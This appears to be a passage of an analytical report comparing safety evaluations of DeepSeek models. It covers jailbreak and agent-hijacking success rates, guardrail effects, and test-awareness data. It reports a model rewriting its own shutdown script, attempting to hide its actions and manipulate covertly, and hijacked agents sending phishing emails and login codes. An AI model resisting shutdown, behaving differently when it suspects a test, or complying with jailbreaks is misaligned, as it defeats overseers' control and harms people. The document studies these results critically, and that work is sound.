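Two outside teams also compared the models. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, sent both models 200 requests from HarmBench and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, grade the responses. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 test questions based on a Chinese standard for AI services. GPT-4o and a Qwen model graded the responses, and people checked a sample. Some of the team work at 360 AI Security Lab, part of a Chinese security company.

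These are the shares of answers that the graders labeled harmful or unsafe:

| Test | V3, direct | R1, direct | V3, jailbreaks | R1, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, no filter | 17.6% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | 18.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| Ying and colleagues, Chinese | 9.3% | 22.5% | Often 95–100% | Typically 80–90% |
| Ying and colleagues, English | 12.9% | 62.2% | Often 95–100% | Typically 85–95% |

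The direct results for Ying and colleagues are simple averages across the four categories they scored. R1 did worse than V3 in every category in both languages, and even the smallest of the eight gaps, 10.3 points, is too large to be due to chance with this many questions.

Marjanović and colleagues found a 12-point gap between R1's and V3's rates of harmful responses, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Their percentages imply that, out of 200 requests, R1 gave 60 harmful responses and V3 gave 36. Half of the difference comes from the 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, of which R1 answered 13 harmfully and V3 answered one. On the other 172 requests the gap is 7 points, which chance could explain.

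Copyright requests can't be the whole explanation for R1's poor HarmBench score, though DeepSeek says they caused much of it. R1 did worse than V3 on the 200 requests that Marjanović and colleagues used, which cover six subjects, none of them copyright.

Neither outside team fully documents how it accessed the models. Marjanović and colleagues ran R1 through Together AI at a temperature of 0.6, but their setup description doesn't say how they accessed V3. Ying and colleagues don't say how they accessed either model. The jailbreak results make it unlikely that the gap arose because a service filter screened V3's answers but not R1's. DeepSeek's filter held V3's unsafe rate under jailbreaks to 2.3%, while the outside teams recorded 66% and close to 100%. If each team used the same route for direct requests and jailbreaks, neither team's V3 answers passed through a filter as effective as DeepSeek's.

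The finding that R1 responds harmfully more often than V3 is therefore well supported for direct requests in Chinese and English. China Unicom's Chinese test is the exception, with harm rates of 0% for R1 and 0.4% for V3, but those rates are too close to zero to rank the models.

The size of the gap is much less certain. It ranges from 7.6 points in DeepSeek's test to 49.3 points in the English test by Ying and colleagues. In their Chinese test, the gap was only 13.2 points. Their paper gives the average gap as 30.4 points in one place and 31.25 in another. Only the second figure matches their table, and both are far from the gap in either language.

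The tests also differ on which subjects R1 got worse in. In DeepSeek's test, R1 was 15.0 points worse on harmful behavior, such as self-harm and invasions of privacy, and 11.6 points worse on illegal behavior, but 0.6 points better on discrimination. Ying and colleagues found R1 worse on discrimination by 13.2 points in Chinese and 33.2 in English.

There may be no gap in other languages. In DeepSeek's 50-language test, V3 scored 75.3% of the possible points and R1 scored 74.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Converted to the same scale, the Chinese and English results are 80.8% for V3 and 73.7% for R1. V3's lead almost disappeared because V3 did worse in the larger set of languages, while R1's score hardly changed. DeepSeek considers a language high-risk if a model scores below 60% in it, which happened in one language for V3 and none for R1.

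### R1 and V3 under jailbreaks

Under jailbreaks, even which model is safer depends on the test. R1 was 49.5 points worse than V3 in DeepSeek's test. It was 6.5 points worse in the test by Marjanović and colleagues, which is within the margin of error of about 9 points. Ying and colleagues found that most attack success rates were lower for R1 than for V3, although both models were easy to jailbreak.

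Differences between the attack suites may explain much of this disagreement. DeepSeek used templates it had collected, while Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 four public examples and had it write the jailbreaks. Ying and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 to rewrite 1,000 questions, and safety experts then refined the attacks. People graded all of V3's and R1's answers in that test, so an automatic grader's mistakes are less likely to explain the reversal.

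The ranking of V3 and R1 also depends on the statistic used. In the test by Marjanović and colleagues, jailbreaks raised the rate of harmful answers by 48.0 points for V3 and 42.5 for R1. Ranking the models by this increase, as the MLCommons benchmark does, would make R1 seem more resistant, even though it gave more harmful answers than V3 both with and without the attacks.

R1 was far more vulnerable than V3 to the templates in DeepSeek's collection, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that R1 was easier to jailbreak in general.

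### Whether reasoning training was the cause

R1 and V3 share the pretrained model V3-Base but differ in several parts of their post-training, so comparing the finished models can't show whether the reasoning training made R1 less safe.

Marjanović and colleagues write that R1 had not undergone extensive safety training, and suggest that reasoning training itself may also have weakened its safety. Ying and colleagues instead blame R1's visible reasoning trace, which they say gives attackers more to work with. That explanation fits their own results poorly, because an attacker would gain most from reading the trace when refining a jailbreak, yet R1 resisted the jailbreaks in their tests slightly better than V3 did. For direct requests, the trace could raise the score simply by giving a grader more harmful text to find.

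A later pair of models showed a different pattern. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University tested V3-0324, R1-0528 and both modes of V3.1. The team wrote 120 direct requests modeled on HarmBench and 96 jailbreaks, and graded the answers with StrongREJECT, a scoring method that considers whether an answer is specific and convincing as well as whether the model refused. These are the rates of successful requests:

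| | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.1, thinking off | V3.1, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 30.8% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 66.7% | 39.6% | 34.4% | 25.0% |

R1-0528, the updated reasoning model, did about as well on direct requests as V3-0324, the updated chat model. Jailbreaks succeeded less often against R1-0528, by 27.1 percentage points, which is about twice the margin of error. These results count against the claim that reasoning training always makes DeepSeek's models less safe.

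V3.1 can run with thinking on or off, so the two modes can be compared on the same weights. Turning thinking on lowered the jailbreak success rate by 9.4 points (9 of 96 prompts), which is within the margin of error. The effect varies between developers' models. With thinking on, the jailbreak success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 75.0% to 33.3%, but the success rate for direct requests rose from 18.3% to 32.5%.

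Switching thinking on and off measures the effect of reasoning while the model answers. It doesn't measure how reasoning training changed the weights, because those changes affect both modes. To measure that, a developer would have to train two models from V3-Base with the same safety data and give only one of them the reasoning training. Until someone does, the cause of R1's worse results remains unknown.

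### R1-0528 compared with R1

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation is the best-matched test of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 because, as TechRepublic reported, CAISI ran all three sets of weights itself. In its announcement, NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model" in the results for both jailbreaks and agent hijacking. This supports the claims that R1-0528 improved on R1 and that V3.1 did not improve on R1-0528.

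The announcement doesn't show how large these differences were, because it gives figures only for R1-0528 and no margins of error. In the jailbreak test, R1-0528 responded to 94% of malicious requests. If it was the most secure of the three models on this test, it was at most 6 percentage points better than R1 or V3.1, since neither could have responded to more than 100%.

A gap that small could easily be chance unless the sample is large. If R1's true rate was 97% and R1-0528's was 94%, CAISI would have needed about 365 requests per model for the gap to exceed the margin of error, treating the two sets of answers as separate samples. Scores this close to 100% also can't show that the improvement was unimportant. In practice, an attacker with a downloaded copy of any of the three models would have succeeded almost every time.

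TechRepublic reports a slightly different jailbreak result of 95–100% for DeepSeek's models. This range excludes NIST's 94% and isn't broken down by version, so it can't establish how the versions rank.

The reported hijacking rates should separate the versions better because they are further from 100%. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model sent none.

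The 37% for R1 and the 48% for V3.1 come from different tasks, so they don't show that V3.1 was worse. NIST's average for R1-0528, 12 times the US rate, can't be converted into a percentage for comparison without the US average. Comparing the ratios instead would make R1, at about 9 times the US rate on its task, look better than R1-0528, which contradicts CAISI's own ranking.

CAISI, a US government body, carried out the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to assess leading Chinese models. In the announcement, the Commerce Secretary presents the results as evidence of American dominance. This political context is a reason to look carefully at how CAISI compared DeepSeek with US companies. It matters less for the order of the three DeepSeek versions, since CAISI has no obvious interest in ranking R1-0528 above V3.1.

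An independent test suggests the opposite. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, publishes automated reports on individual models. R1 passed 56% of the tests in the "Trust & Safety" category, which covers harmful content, in Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 Security Report*, while R1-0528 passed only 39% in the *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report*.

The reports also give failure counts, which indicate whether the test sets were the same size. R1 failed 222 tests (44%) and R1-0528 failed 304 (61%), which implies totals of about 505 and 498. Given rounding, both sets could have contained 500 tests. At that size, the 17-point difference is well outside the margin of error of about 6 points.

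Test sets of equal size can still contain different prompts, and the route, system prompt or grader could also have changed between the two reports. R1 and R1-0528 both passed 56% in a category for protecting a company's brand, with 158 and 159 failures, so whatever caused the drop in Trust & Safety didn't lower every score. The cause could have been a real change in how R1-0528 handles harmful requests, or a change in the Trust & Safety prompts.

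Promptfoo's result is too uncertain to overturn CAISI's ranking, but it leaves the improvement from R1 to R1-0528 without independent support. Both tests may be right, since R1-0528 could have become slightly harder to jailbreak or hijack while answering more of the requests in Promptfoo's set.

### V3.1 compared with R1-0528

The FlagEval results conflict with CAISI's ranking of V3.1. With thinking on, jailbreaks succeeded against V3.1 25.0% of the time, compared with 39.6% for R1-0528. This 14.6-point improvement is barely larger than the 13.1-point margin of error. With thinking off, V3.1 was 5.2 points better than R1-0528, well within the margin.

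The success rate fell from 66.7% for V3-0324 to 34.4% for V3.1's non-thinking mode, a drop too large for chance to explain. V3.1 therefore did better than its predecessor under jailbreaks in both matched comparisons, while results on direct requests barely changed.

The main weakness of this test is its mix of hosts. DeepSeek removed V3-0324 and R1-0528 from its API when it launched V3.1, so the FlagEval team used both the official service and outside companies for the DeepSeek models. V3.1 may have run on DeepSeek's service and the older models elsewhere.

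A service filter on V3.1 alone is unlikely to explain its jailbreak score, because it should also have lowered the score on direct requests. DeepSeek's 2025 filter removed about two thirds of unsafe answers to direct requests. A similar filter would have cut a rate of 30% to about 10%, but V3.1 scored 28.3% and 26.7%. Differences in templates or quantization remain possible explanations.

How much V3.1 seems to have improved on direct requests also depends on the grader. The FlagEval team used GPT-4.1 mini to check whether answers to harmful prompts contained enough detail to assist a harmful activity. It flagged 31.9% of the answers from R1 and 19.2% of those from V3.1 with thinking on. StrongREJECT's rates for direct requests to R1-0528 and V3.1 were much closer, at 30.0% and 26.7%.

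CAISI and the FlagEval team may disagree because they used different jailbreaks. CAISI's common technique gave scores near the ceiling, while the FlagEval jailbreaks gave scores nearer the middle of the scale. They may also have run V3.1 in different modes. In the FlagEval test, V3.1's advantage over R1-0528 was larger than chance only with thinking on, and NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether CAISI had it on.

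The claim that V3.1 did not continue R1-0528's gain is unproven. CAISI's ranking supports it, but the only version-by-version jailbreak rates point to an improvement. The FlagEval team didn't include the original R1, so its results don't show whether R1-0528 improved on it.

### V3.2

CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation two months before the full V3.2 release, and its July 2026 assessment describes tests of DeepSeek V4, so neither shows whether safety changed from V3.1 to V3.2.

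*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) does contain safety scores for V3.2, but it compares the model with its short-lived variant V3.2-Speciale. These are the attack success rates:

| | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

The benchmark averages these scores over six subjects, such as privacy, hate and misinformation. V3.2's score on direct requests was 0% in five subjects and 2% in the sixth. The scores come in steps of 2 points, which suggests 50 requests per subject, so V3.2 probably gave one harmful answer out of 300. V3.2-Speciale did worst on privacy, where its score on direct requests was 26%.

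The difference between V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale is large, so a report of "V3.2's safety" has to name the variant. The difference isn't evidence of a change over time, because V3.2-Speciale is a variant of V3.2 and not its predecessor.

Comparing these scores with the FlagEval results would fail the first requirement, because the two teams used different requests, attacks and graders. V3.1's jailbreak success rate with thinking off was 34.4% in the FlagEval test. Compared with that figure, V3.2 would seem about 25 points better and V3.2-Speciale 11 points worse, but both differences could come entirely from the tests. Similarly, V3.2's near-zero score on direct requests could reflect a very cautious model or an easy set of questions.

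A tester could settle the question by running the downloaded weights of V3.1 and V3.2 on the same requests, with the same grader, and with thinking both on and off. The test would need to be much larger than FlagEval's. For example, if the true success rates were 15% and 10%, it would take about 335 requests per version for the 5-point difference to exceed the margin of error, or fewer with a paired comparison.

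### Verdicts on the claims

| Claim | Best evidence | Remaining confounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 was less safe than V3 on direct requests | DeepSeek's test without the filter; Marjanović and colleagues and Ying and colleagues found the same direction | Incomplete information about routes in the outside tests; results vary greatly by language and subject | Supported in Chinese and English, but the size is uncertain |
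| R1 was easier to jailbreak than V3 | DeepSeek's test, with a gap of 49.5 points | Different attack suites; Ying and colleagues found the reverse | True for DeepSeek's templates, not established in general |
| Reasoning training made R1 less safe | R1 and V3 share a base model | DeepSeek changed other parts of post-training too | Not shown |
| R1-0528 was safer than R1 | CAISI's ranking, as reported by NIST | Jailbreak scores near 100%; no published margin in the announcement; Promptfoo found the reverse | Plausible but unconfirmed; at most 6 points on CAISI's jailbreak test |
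| V3.1 did not improve on R1-0528 | CAISI's ranking | *FlagEval Findings Report* points the other way, with mixed hosts and only 96 jailbreaks | Unresolved |
| V3.2 was safer, or less safe, than its predecessors | *ForesightSafety Bench*, which compares V3.2 with V3.2-Speciale | Setting its scores beside older ones changes the requests, attacks and grader | No verdict possible from this evidence |

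## Claims about V4 and V4.1

Tests of DeepSeek's 2026 releases address three claims: V4 Pro refuses plain harmful requests but is no harder to jailbreak than V3.2; V4 Pro 0813 is much safer than the April preview (V4 Pro 0424); and V4.1 Flash is safer than V4. As with the earlier releases, each claim requires matched conditions, a gap too large to be chance, and a consistent result from an independent test.

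### V4 Pro and V3.2 under the same jailbreak

Struppek and colleagues, who work at the research group FAR.AI, tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API in May 2026, when the April preview was the only version. Their requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The API blocked every request that they put plainly. They then tried three attacks:

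| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for V3.2, unchanged | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Second attack | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Third attack | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Further control over the API request |

Every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in every subject. FAR.AI's post doesn't give the number of requests, but the rates would fit a test of 250, with one failure for each of the last two attacks. At that size, the Wilson interval for a perfect score starts at 98.5%, so chance would have little effect on the results. The answers were also useful to an attacker, since V4 Pro kept nearly all of its normal performance on biology, chemistry and coding tasks while jailbroken.

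The unchanged jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro, which shows that an old weakness persisted. Its author had shared it on social media, so DeepSeek could have trained V4 Pro to resist it. Reusing an old attack usually makes a new version look safer than it is, because the developer has had time to respond, but V4 Pro showed no visible benefit.

The result doesn't include a success rate for V3.2 on the same requests. The jailbreak presumably worked on V3.2, or nobody would have shared it. If it worked on 60% of these requests, V4 Pro would be much easier to jailbreak than V3.2, but if it worked on all of them, there would be no measurable change.

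But the claim that V4 Pro is *no harder* to jailbreak doesn't depend on that missing rate. No model can score above 100%, so V3.2 can't have done worse than V4 Pro under the public jailbreak, and it can have done at most 0.4 points worse under the other two attacks. So the claim is close to certain for these attacks and requests. It doesn't extend to weaker attacks, which might succeed less often on V4 Pro than on V3.2. A small gain in resistance could also go undetected when scores are this close to the maximum.

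*ForesightSafety Bench* measured a jailbreak success rate of 9.60% for V3.2, but that figure can't replace the missing score because the two teams used different attacks, requests and graders.

The other half of the claim, that V4 Pro refuses plain requests, is true of the requests FAR.AI sent through DeepSeek's service, though a filter on the API may have contributed to the refusals. It is also unclear whether V4 Pro improved on V3.2, which already answered almost no direct requests in *ForesightSafety Bench*.

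### What CAISI has measured for V4

CAISI has tested V4 from downloaded weights, but its first report, published in May 2026, doesn't show how often the model refuses. The report gives V4 Pro's results on nine benchmarks of cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and compares costs. CAISI found that V4 Pro's capabilities were about eight months behind those of the leading US models. These results help in judging how much harm a jailbroken copy could do.

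The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 does include V4 in its safeguard and security tests. CAISI published it before V4 Pro 0813 came out, so the results can only concern the preview. In its written findings, CAISI ranks GLM-5.2 against the other Chinese models, which include DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6:

| Test | How GLM-5.2 compared with the other Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered them less often, but still much more often than the US models |
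| Jailbreaks | "Potentially" more robust |
| Agent hijacking | "Probably" more robust |

V4 therefore answered sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2, which answered far more of them than the US models did. This is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that the API blocked every plain request. CAISI calls its biology questions sensitive, but wrote its cyber requests to state a malicious or unauthorized purpose. A model may refuse a request that states a criminal purpose and still answer a technical question that would help with a crime. GLM-5.2, for example, refused most of the malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop software exploits as an agent.

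CAISI left the US models' filters on, while V4 ran without one, so the comparison with US models also includes the effect of those filters. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is fairer because neither model had an added filter.

CAISI's cautious wording about jailbreaks is appropriate, at least for the cyber test. With only 30 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so a moderate difference between V4 and GLM-5.2 could be due to chance.

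None of these findings shows whether V4 is safer than an earlier DeepSeek model. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in 2025, but with different tests. For capabilities, it compares models across different tests by fitting one statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 15 benchmarks, including older ones. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two, which puts all 35 on one scale. CAISI has fitted such scales only for overall and cyber capabilities. Because the weights are open, it could run R1-0528 or V3.1 on the 2026 safeguard tests, which would provide the same kind of link for safety.

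### V4 Pro 0813 and the April preview

The evidence that safety improved within V4 comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy that DeepSeek commissioned to assess V4 Pro 0813. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reported that the August version was "much safer" than the April one. Concordia AI, in its own summary of the assessment, calls the improvement substantial.

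The assessment is large. According to Souissi (2026), in Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, it runs to 84 pages and covers 36 evaluations. Sixteen measured capabilities, 13 measured how the model tends to behave, and seven measured its resistance to attacks. Concordia AI ran V4 Pro 0813 with and without added guardrails, and compared it with the preview, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. These are the findings in its summary for the five risk areas:

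| Risk area | Finding for V4 Pro 0813 | Change from 0424 given in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Can help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself | None |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory problems | None |
| Chemistry | Knows a great deal, but is not the strongest model tested | None |
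| Harmful manipulation | Avoids persuasion on harmful topics less than other models do | Less capable of covert manipulation; avoids harmful persuasion much more often |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long | None |

The summary describes a change from the preview only for manipulation. The model became more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, which is the kind of improvement safety training aims for. It also became worse at manipulating people without their noticing. That lowers the danger too, but it is a loss of ability, and a later version with better language skills could reverse it without any change in safety training.

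The same distinction applies to the overall result. A model can be less dangerous because it refuses more or because it knows less, and nearly half of Concordia AI's evaluations measured capabilities. Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk once people are using a model. To know whether V4 Pro 0813 refuses more than 0424, a reader needs both versions' scores on the behavior and attack tests alone.

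Under adaptive jailbreaks, V4 Pro 0813's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the risk area. Because scores range from 0 to 100, the area with the largest drop must have started at about 65 or higher and ended at about 35 or lower. The area with the smallest drop must have ended at about 60 or lower.

These drops don't measure progress since the preview. Suppose jailbreaks cut 0424's safety score from 60 to 20 and 0813's from 90 to 35. The newer version would have lost 55 points instead of 40, yet it would be safer both with and without jailbreaks.

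FAR.AI's test can't supply the preview's missing score, because Concordia AI used different attacks and requests, and a safety score out of 100 may not be a percentage of refusals. FAR.AI's attacks left V4 Pro 0424 with at most 2% of its refusals, while V4 Pro 0813 might have kept as many as 60 points in one area of Concordia AI's test. Running FAR.AI's three attacks on the 0813 weights would show directly whether DeepSeek fixed those weaknesses.

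### Whose guardrails, and whether the gain survives without them

Guardrails improved V4 Pro 0813's robustness to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. They also reduced how often it rewrote a shutdown script, from 40% to 12% of relevant cases.

These ranges don't show how much protection remained under attack. The guarded model still lost about 47 points if the smallest guardrail gain occurred in the area with the largest drop, but the guardrails more than made up for the attack if the largest gain occurred in the area with the smallest drop. Distinguishing these cases requires scores for each area.

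Concordia AI doesn't name the supplier of the guardrails in its summary. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, calls them DeepSeek's guardrails. This is plausible because DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but a single news article is weak evidence. Faisal also doesn't say whether they are the optional checks that DeepSeek added to its API in November 2026.

On 13 August, DeepSeek replaced 0424 with 0813 under the same API name, deepseek-v4-pro, so the public service never offered both versions at once. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported that requests for V4 Pro would go to V4.1 Flash from 14 September. DeepSeek's guide to thinking mode still gives separate settings for deepseek-v4-pro, so the company may have changed that plan. If DeepSeek kept to the plan, customers could never have used V4 Pro 0813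 with the November checks.

Concordia AI describes its work as black-box API testing, meaning it sent requests and studied the answers, not the model's internals. To test both versions that way, it must have tested them at different times, used another host for at least one, or received access that the public didn't have. Any of these could have changed the filter or settings along with the version. The thinking mode may have changed too, since DeepSeek renamed V4 Pro's effort levels in August.

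It is therefore unclear whether the gain over 0424 holds without guardrails. Concordia AI's summary reports an overall improvement without separating guarded and unguarded results. If the comparison tested 0424 without guardrails and 0813 with them, the guardrails could produce a gain of 18 to 47 points under attack even if the weights were identical. If both versions ran without guardrails, the gain came from the model itself. Stan writes that the gains depend on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around, but "safeguards" could mean the model's training or the added guardrails.

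Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than with them, which matters to anyone who downloads the model.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. This result ranks the models themselves only if the others had equivalent guardrails.

### DeepSeek's payment and the model's suspicions

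DeepSeek paid for the assessment. Concordia AI states that the two agreed the fee in advance, independently of the results, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results.

These terms remove the most direct ways for a client to influence a report, but some incentives remain because DeepSeek chose the evaluator and an evaluator may hope for more work. Concordia AI still published results that embarrass DeepSeek, including the 40% shutdown figure and the large drops under attack, so payment is a weak reason to doubt those results. It is a better reason to want confirmation of the improvement over 0424, which favors DeepSeek. No independent test has yet compared the two versions.

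The model's awareness of being tested is a more specific problem. Concordia AI audited its test logs and found frequent signs of this awareness on some common benchmarks, including the one on shutdown resistance. Faisal reports such signs in 80% of the shutdown runs without guardrails.

If the 40% and the 80% describe the same set of runs, then out of every 100 runs, 40 ended with a rewritten script and only 20 showed no sign of suspicion. So at least 20 of the 40 rewrites happened in runs where the model seemed to suspect a test.

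| | Runs | Possible rewrites | Possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suspicion | 80 | 20 to 40 | 25% to 50% |
| No signs | 20 | 0 to 20 | 0% to 100% |

The model often rewrote the script even when it suspected a test, so suspicion didn't reliably make it behave well. But the rate at which it rewrites the script when it suspects nothing could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and that rate matters most outside a laboratory. Suspicion could lower the rate if a model thinks someone is watching, or raise it if the model treats the script as a puzzle with no real consequences.

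A tester would also need the share of suspicious runs for 0424 to judge the trend, because a rise in suspicion could explain some of the improvement.

The method in *ShutdownMod* (2026) could help. It takes a recording of an agent at work, inserts a shutdown instruction partway through, and tests what the model does next. Testers can make new scenarios from almost any recorded task, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. The study tested seven models, including V4 Pro. Testers could give 0424 and 0813 the same recordings and compare their responses case by case, with identical histories up to the shutdown instruction.

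### V4.1 Flash and V4

The main evidence that V4.1 Flash is safer than V4 is Fangcun AI's study of the October update, V4.1 Flash-1017, which found that it did better than earlier V4 models in several agent tests. InternetUA's *Недоліки відкритості* (2026), a Ukrainian news article about the study, adds that the model tried less often to hide its actions, explained its reasoning more openly and responded better to psychologically vulnerable people. Fangcun AI has no declared financial tie to DeepSeek, which makes this evidence more independent than the Concordia AI assessment. According to Reuters, the tests examined how agents behave, so they don't show whether V4.1 Flash is harder to jailbreak.

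Model size varies across V4 and V4.1. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, reports that V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and built-in vision. V4 came in two sizes, Flash and Pro, so V4.1 Flash can match at most one of them. DeepSeek also changed the architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a significant gap between V4 Flash and V4 Pro on knowledge tasks, so "better than V4" is unclear unless the writer specifies which one.

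The thinking mode is uncertain too. V4.1 Flash's effort levels have no exact counterparts among V4's modes, and the news reports on Fangcun AI's study don't give the settings for either model.

Fangcun AI's access to the older checkpoints is also in doubt. By October, when it ran its tests, DeepSeek's public API was sending requests for V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash, and V4 Pro 0424 had been unavailable since August. Of the V4 checkpoints, at most V4 Pro 0813 was still available there. Any scores for the older checkpoints must therefore come from earlier tests or another host.

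Whether a comparison should hold model size constant depends on the question. For a company whose requests DeepSeek moved from V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash, the useful comparison is between those two models as the service runs them, whatever their sizes. A tester who wants to know whether DeepSeek's safety training improved has to separate the effects of that training from those of changes in architecture and size. Testers can't completely separate them using the public weights, because no V4.1 model has the same architecture as a V4 model.

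A tester can still account for the choice of mode by running V4.1 Flash at several effort levels, and V4 Flash and V4 Pro in each of their modes. If V4.1 Flash gave fewer harmful answers at every level than either older model did in any mode, mode could not explain the difference. If the models' ranges of scores overlapped, which model gave fewer harmful answers would depend on the settings people use.

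Test recognition affects V4.1 Flash as well. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark on the safety of models that control robots, counted how often a model's reasoning showed that it suspected a test. V4.1 Flash did so in 255 of 660 hazardous episodes, or 39%. The share ranged from 9% to 61% across six groups of 110 episodes. A revised grading prompt that also counted hedged suspicions raised the overall share only to 42%, and a different grader using that prompt gave 40% on 487 episodes, so the result doesn't depend much on the grader.

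*SayDo* also found signs of suspicion in 31% of episodes on harmless control tasks, only about 8 points fewer than on the hazardous ones. This fits Fangcun AI's finding, reported by InternetUA, that V4.1 Flash-1017 tends to mistake real tasks for tests. If the model treats much of its ordinary work as a test, its test behavior may be closer to its normal behavior than the 39% suggests. Fangcun AI found no direct evidence that the tendency causes harm, but recommended studying it more systematically. Comparing the two versions requires knowing whether V4.1 Flash suspects tests more often than V4 did, which neither study's figures show.

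DeepSeek's own publications contain little evidence about this claim. In the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company writes that its evaluation of the post-trained model concentrates on reasoning and agent skills, such as coding and visual tasks.

Fangcun AI also advised developers to test interim updates as carefully as major releases, because small changes can affect behavior. Comparing the launch version of V4.1 Flash with the 1017 update would follow that advice, but it would not measure the difference between V4 and V4.1.

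Third parties can also quickly undo any safety improvement in the weights. InternetUA reports that on 24 October, a week after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017, the startup Abliteration AI published a modified version with weaker restrictions.

### Verdicts on the claims

| Claim | Best evidence | Remaining confounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro refuses plain harmful requests | Struppek and colleagues: the official API blocked all of them | A filter may have helped; CAISI found V4 readier than GLM-5.2 to answer sensitive biology questions | Supported for overtly dangerous requests to the preview through the API |
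| V4 Pro is no harder to jailbreak than V3.2 | Struppek and colleagues: 98–100% success, including an unchanged V3.2 jailbreak | No V3.2 rate on the same requests; scores near 100% | Supported for the three attacks tested; whether V4 Pro is easier to jailbreak is unknown |
| V4 Pro 0813 is much safer than 0424 | Concordia AI's comparison of the two versions | Guardrails, access route and test recognition; DeepSeek paid, and no independent test compares the versions | Plausible but unconfirmed; not established for the weights alone |
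| V4.1 Flash is safer than V4 | Fangcun AI's agent tests, as reported by Reuters | Size, architecture and probably host differed; mode not reported; test recognition | Plausible for some agent behavior; no verdict on jailbreaks or on safety training |
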